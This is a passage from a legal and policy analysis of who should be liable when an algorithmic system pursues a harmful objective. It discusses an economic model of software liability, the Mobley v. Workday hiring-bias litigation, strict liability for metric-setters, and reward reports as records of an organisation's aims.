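Whether the agency or the vendor is liable may matter less than it seems. If the law made the vendor liable, the vendor could raise its price or refuse the contract until the agency changed the target. But the recipients take no part in that negotiation, so if neither the agency nor the vendor is liable, nobody will bargain on their behalf.

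Bargaining also fails if the buyer misjudges the product. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, model a maker who sells prediction software to a user, who can then spend time checking whether acting on a prediction is worthwhile. If the user knows how accurate the software is, the user should pay for all the harm. Someone who expects to pay for mistakes won't pay much for poor software, so the maker has a reason to build a good product. But people often trust software too much. A maker can then sell them a worse product at a high price, so it helps to hold the maker liable for some of the harm.

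The difficulty is that a user who pays nothing has no reason to check. A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose software that tells a clinic which patients it can safely treat is wrong about 20% of those it clears, and treating one of them by mistake does £10,000 of harm. Half of all patients would gain nothing from the treatment anyway, and a doctor can find out which by spending £400 of her time. If the clinic bears 40% of any harm, the check is worth

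20% × 50% × £4,000 = £400,

which is just enough to pay for it. If the clinic wrongly believes that the software makes mistakes in only 10% of cases, it has to bear 80% of the harm before it will check:

10% × 50% × £8,000 = £400.

That leaves only 20% for the maker, who then has less reason to improve the software.

Obidzinski and Oytana find that a negligence rule generally solves this. The maker pays for all the harm if the software falls below a set quality standard, and otherwise the user does. They acknowledge that the rule could work badly in practice, because a regulator may set the standard too high or too low, and a court may struggle to tell how much a maker invested in quality.

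Their model assumes that harm comes only from wrong predictions, so it doesn't cover a bad objective. In the benefits case, charging the vendor for poor predictions would encourage it to get better at finding people who don't return forms. But the point about checking still applies, because if the vendor had to pay for everything, the agency would have no reason to spend £80,000 on visits or to reconsider its target.

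### Suing the vendor as the customer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how far a software vendor is liable for decisions it helps its customers make. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him. Judge Rita Lin let his disparate-impact claims proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). American discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", and she held that Workday could be one if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants.

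Lin tested Workday's objections with the example of a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the software don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

She also drew a limit. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". This limit makes sense for spreadsheets, but it could help a vendor that faithfully builds what a customer ordered. In the benefits case, the vendor might say that it only carried out the agency's instruction to find savings. The agency could answer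 that the instruction named nobody and that the model chose the 1,000 people. (The comparison is loose, since Mobley's case depends on the wording of employment statutes.)

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under the precedents Lin applied, knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it.

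Workday is the vendor, and no court has held it liable in Mobley v. Workday. Judge Lin's order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Hilbert is therefore wrong to cite the case as one in which a court held a company liable for deploying AI.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss claims under California law. The company's headquarters in the state gave those claims enough of a basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

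On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and not to let Mobley's side sue on behalf of other applicants, who could number in the millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three features in dispute, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, it seriously weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

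Treating the vendor as an agent gives applicants another party to sue, but it doesn't release the employer from liability. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Should the metric-setter pay without proof of fault?

A simpler rule would make whoever set the objective pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. This makes sense because the metric-setter can change the objective, often for much less than anyone else would have to spend. It also knows what it wanted and what it left out, which the people it hurt usually don't. Making it pay regardless of fault removes the incentive to stay ignorant that a fault rule can create. Payment can also be quick, as the Robodebt refunds were.

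One objection is that such a rule would make organisations too cautious. Suppose a hospital could adopt a new score that would make each of 1,000 patients £1,000 better off and each of 50 others £10,000 worse off. The change would do £1 million of good and £500,000 of harm. If the hospital has to pay for the harm and can't charge for the good, it will keep the old score.

Scarcity also makes it hard to identify the harm a metric causes. If a hospital's care programme has only 100 places, every metric leaves somebody out. A court can't compensate everyone who missed a place, so it would have to compare the hospital's metric with one that a sensible hospital would have used. Courts make nearly the same comparison in claims for negligence or defective design.

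A third difficulty is that managers might stop stating objectives if setting a target makes them liable. A director could instead tell staff to "improve efficiency" and reward whoever saves the most. In the die-roll experiments, people asked for more dishonesty when they could leave the request vague. Lawmakers could prevent this by charging the organisation that uses the system instead of the person who wrote the target, and letting courts infer the objective from what the organisation rewarded, as Australian judges did with Captain Cook College.

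The hardest objection is that some harmful objectives are lawful policy choices. A parliament may decide to spend less on disability benefits, and the people left poorer usually can't claim compensation. Beckers and Teubner object to strict liability partly because it would make people pay for losses from lawful decisions as well as unlawful ones. They also say that their own rules would need adapting for public bodies. In the United States, federal law already bars many negligence claims over officials' policy judgements.

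These objections are weaker if strict liability covers only what people were already entitled to. In the benefits case, the agency would repay the £1.5 million to the 300 people who still qualified, without anyone having to prove carelessness, and would owe nothing to the other 100. If parliament had made returning the form a condition of the benefit, the 300 would have no claim either, and their complaint would be with parliament.

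Liability for losses beyond the missed payments, such as an eviction, could depend on fault, with the agency having to prove that it took care. Hilbert proposes a similar shift in the burden of proof when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, because outsiders can't see how the system works. A 2023 US Senate bill took this approach to AI in finance. Ayres and Balkin describe the bill as making people strictly liable for breaches of securities law unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them. The agency could recover part of its costs from the vendor if the vendor knew about the problem or skipped its tests. The caseworkers would pay nothing, because they didn't set the target or write the 30-day rule.

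### Making organisations write the objective down

An agency would need records to prove that it took care. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed *reward reports*, which state what a learning system optimises for and why. The system's designers update them as it changes. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to record similar information. Canada already requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they automate certain decisions about the public.

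A useful record for the benefits case could fit on one page:

- *Objective:* save £2 million from 1,000 reviews. The director approved it.
- *Alternative rejected:* find people who no longer qualify. This would have required new assessments of old files.
- *Left out:* whether someone who doesn't return the form still qualifies.
- *Check:* a named official will visit 100 people whose payments have stopped and report after three months.

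Writing the third line might have been enough to make someone object. But the vendor would have had to supply it, because the director probably didn't know how the model had learned to find savings.

There is little evidence that such records prevent harm. Gavin Williamson's public letter didn't prevent the harm from England's 2020 exam grades. Organisations may also fail to comply with disclosure rules. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish audits of possible bias, with fines that Mills puts at up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The audits also compare how often a tool selects people from different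 groups, but don't cover what the tool predicts or who chose what it should predict.

Organisations may also write less candidly if their records can be used against them. A director's note of what a metric leaves out could become as guarded as the in-house lawyer's warning about Robodebt. Lawmakers could offset this by treating an honest record, together with proper testing, as evidence of care, and by presuming carelessness if an organisation has no record. A director in the benefits case who kept no record would then have to explain to a court why nobody asked what happened to people who didn't return the form.
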